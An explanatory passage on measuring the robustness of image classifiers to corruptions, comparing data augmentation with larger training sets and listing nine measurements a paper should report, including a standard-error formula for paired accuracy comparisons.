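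The advantage of augmentation is about 15 points on the three noise corruptions and averages five points across the other 12. The network trained on more data did better on fog, by five points, and on changed brightness, by six.

On renditions and difficult photographs, the extra data helped much more than augmentation did. Augmentation barely helped on ImageNet-A, where the problem is not image quality. Someone who tested only on ImageNet-C would conclude that augmentation is better than extra data, and someone who tested only on ImageNet-A would conclude the opposite. Basart and colleagues give no result on real blur for the network trained on 1,000 times as much data, so the comparison closest to everyday blurry photographs is missing.

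### What a paper should report

Before claiming that more data does or does not make a model robust, a paper should report these measurements:

1. Clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and the gap at every dataset size. At least three sizes are necessary to see whether a curve is levelling off, and a claim about unlimited data should include the uncertainty in the ceiling.

2. Results with only the amount of data changed. The source of the images, the network and the augmentation should stay the same. Because a larger dataset can also mean more training steps, the paper should give results for a fixed number of steps and for training until accuracy stops improving.

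3. Effective robustness, with the trend line and the models used to fit it.

4. Accuracy for each corruption and severity, including the worst case. If the augmentation resembles some of the test corruptions, a second average should leave those out.

5. A description of the corruptions already in the training data. For web collections, this means searching for similar images and, if possible, repeating the training without them.

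6. Reference points for the gap. A network trained on the test corruption shows how much accuracy is recoverable, and human results show how hard the images are for people. For models that also read text, accuracy without the image is essential.

7. Results on corruptions chosen to be unlike the training images, as in CIFAR-10-C-bar or LAION-C, and on real photographs with the same kind of damage.

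8. The uncertainty of each comparison. If one network alone is right on $b$ of $n$ images and the other alone on $c$, their accuracies differ by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, $b = 100$ and $c = 60$, the difference is 4 points and its standard error about 1.3. Repeated training runs are also necessary, because this formula covers only the choice of test images.

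9. How the researchers chose the corruption strengths and other settings. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which tests the language model GLM-5.3 with added vision, is a good example. Its authors used 180 questions to select two severe corruptions and the other 1,550 to confirm the effect. They gave each result a 97.5% confidence interval, so that the two intervals together have at least 95% confidence, and limited their conclusion to that set of questions and those versions of the corruptions.
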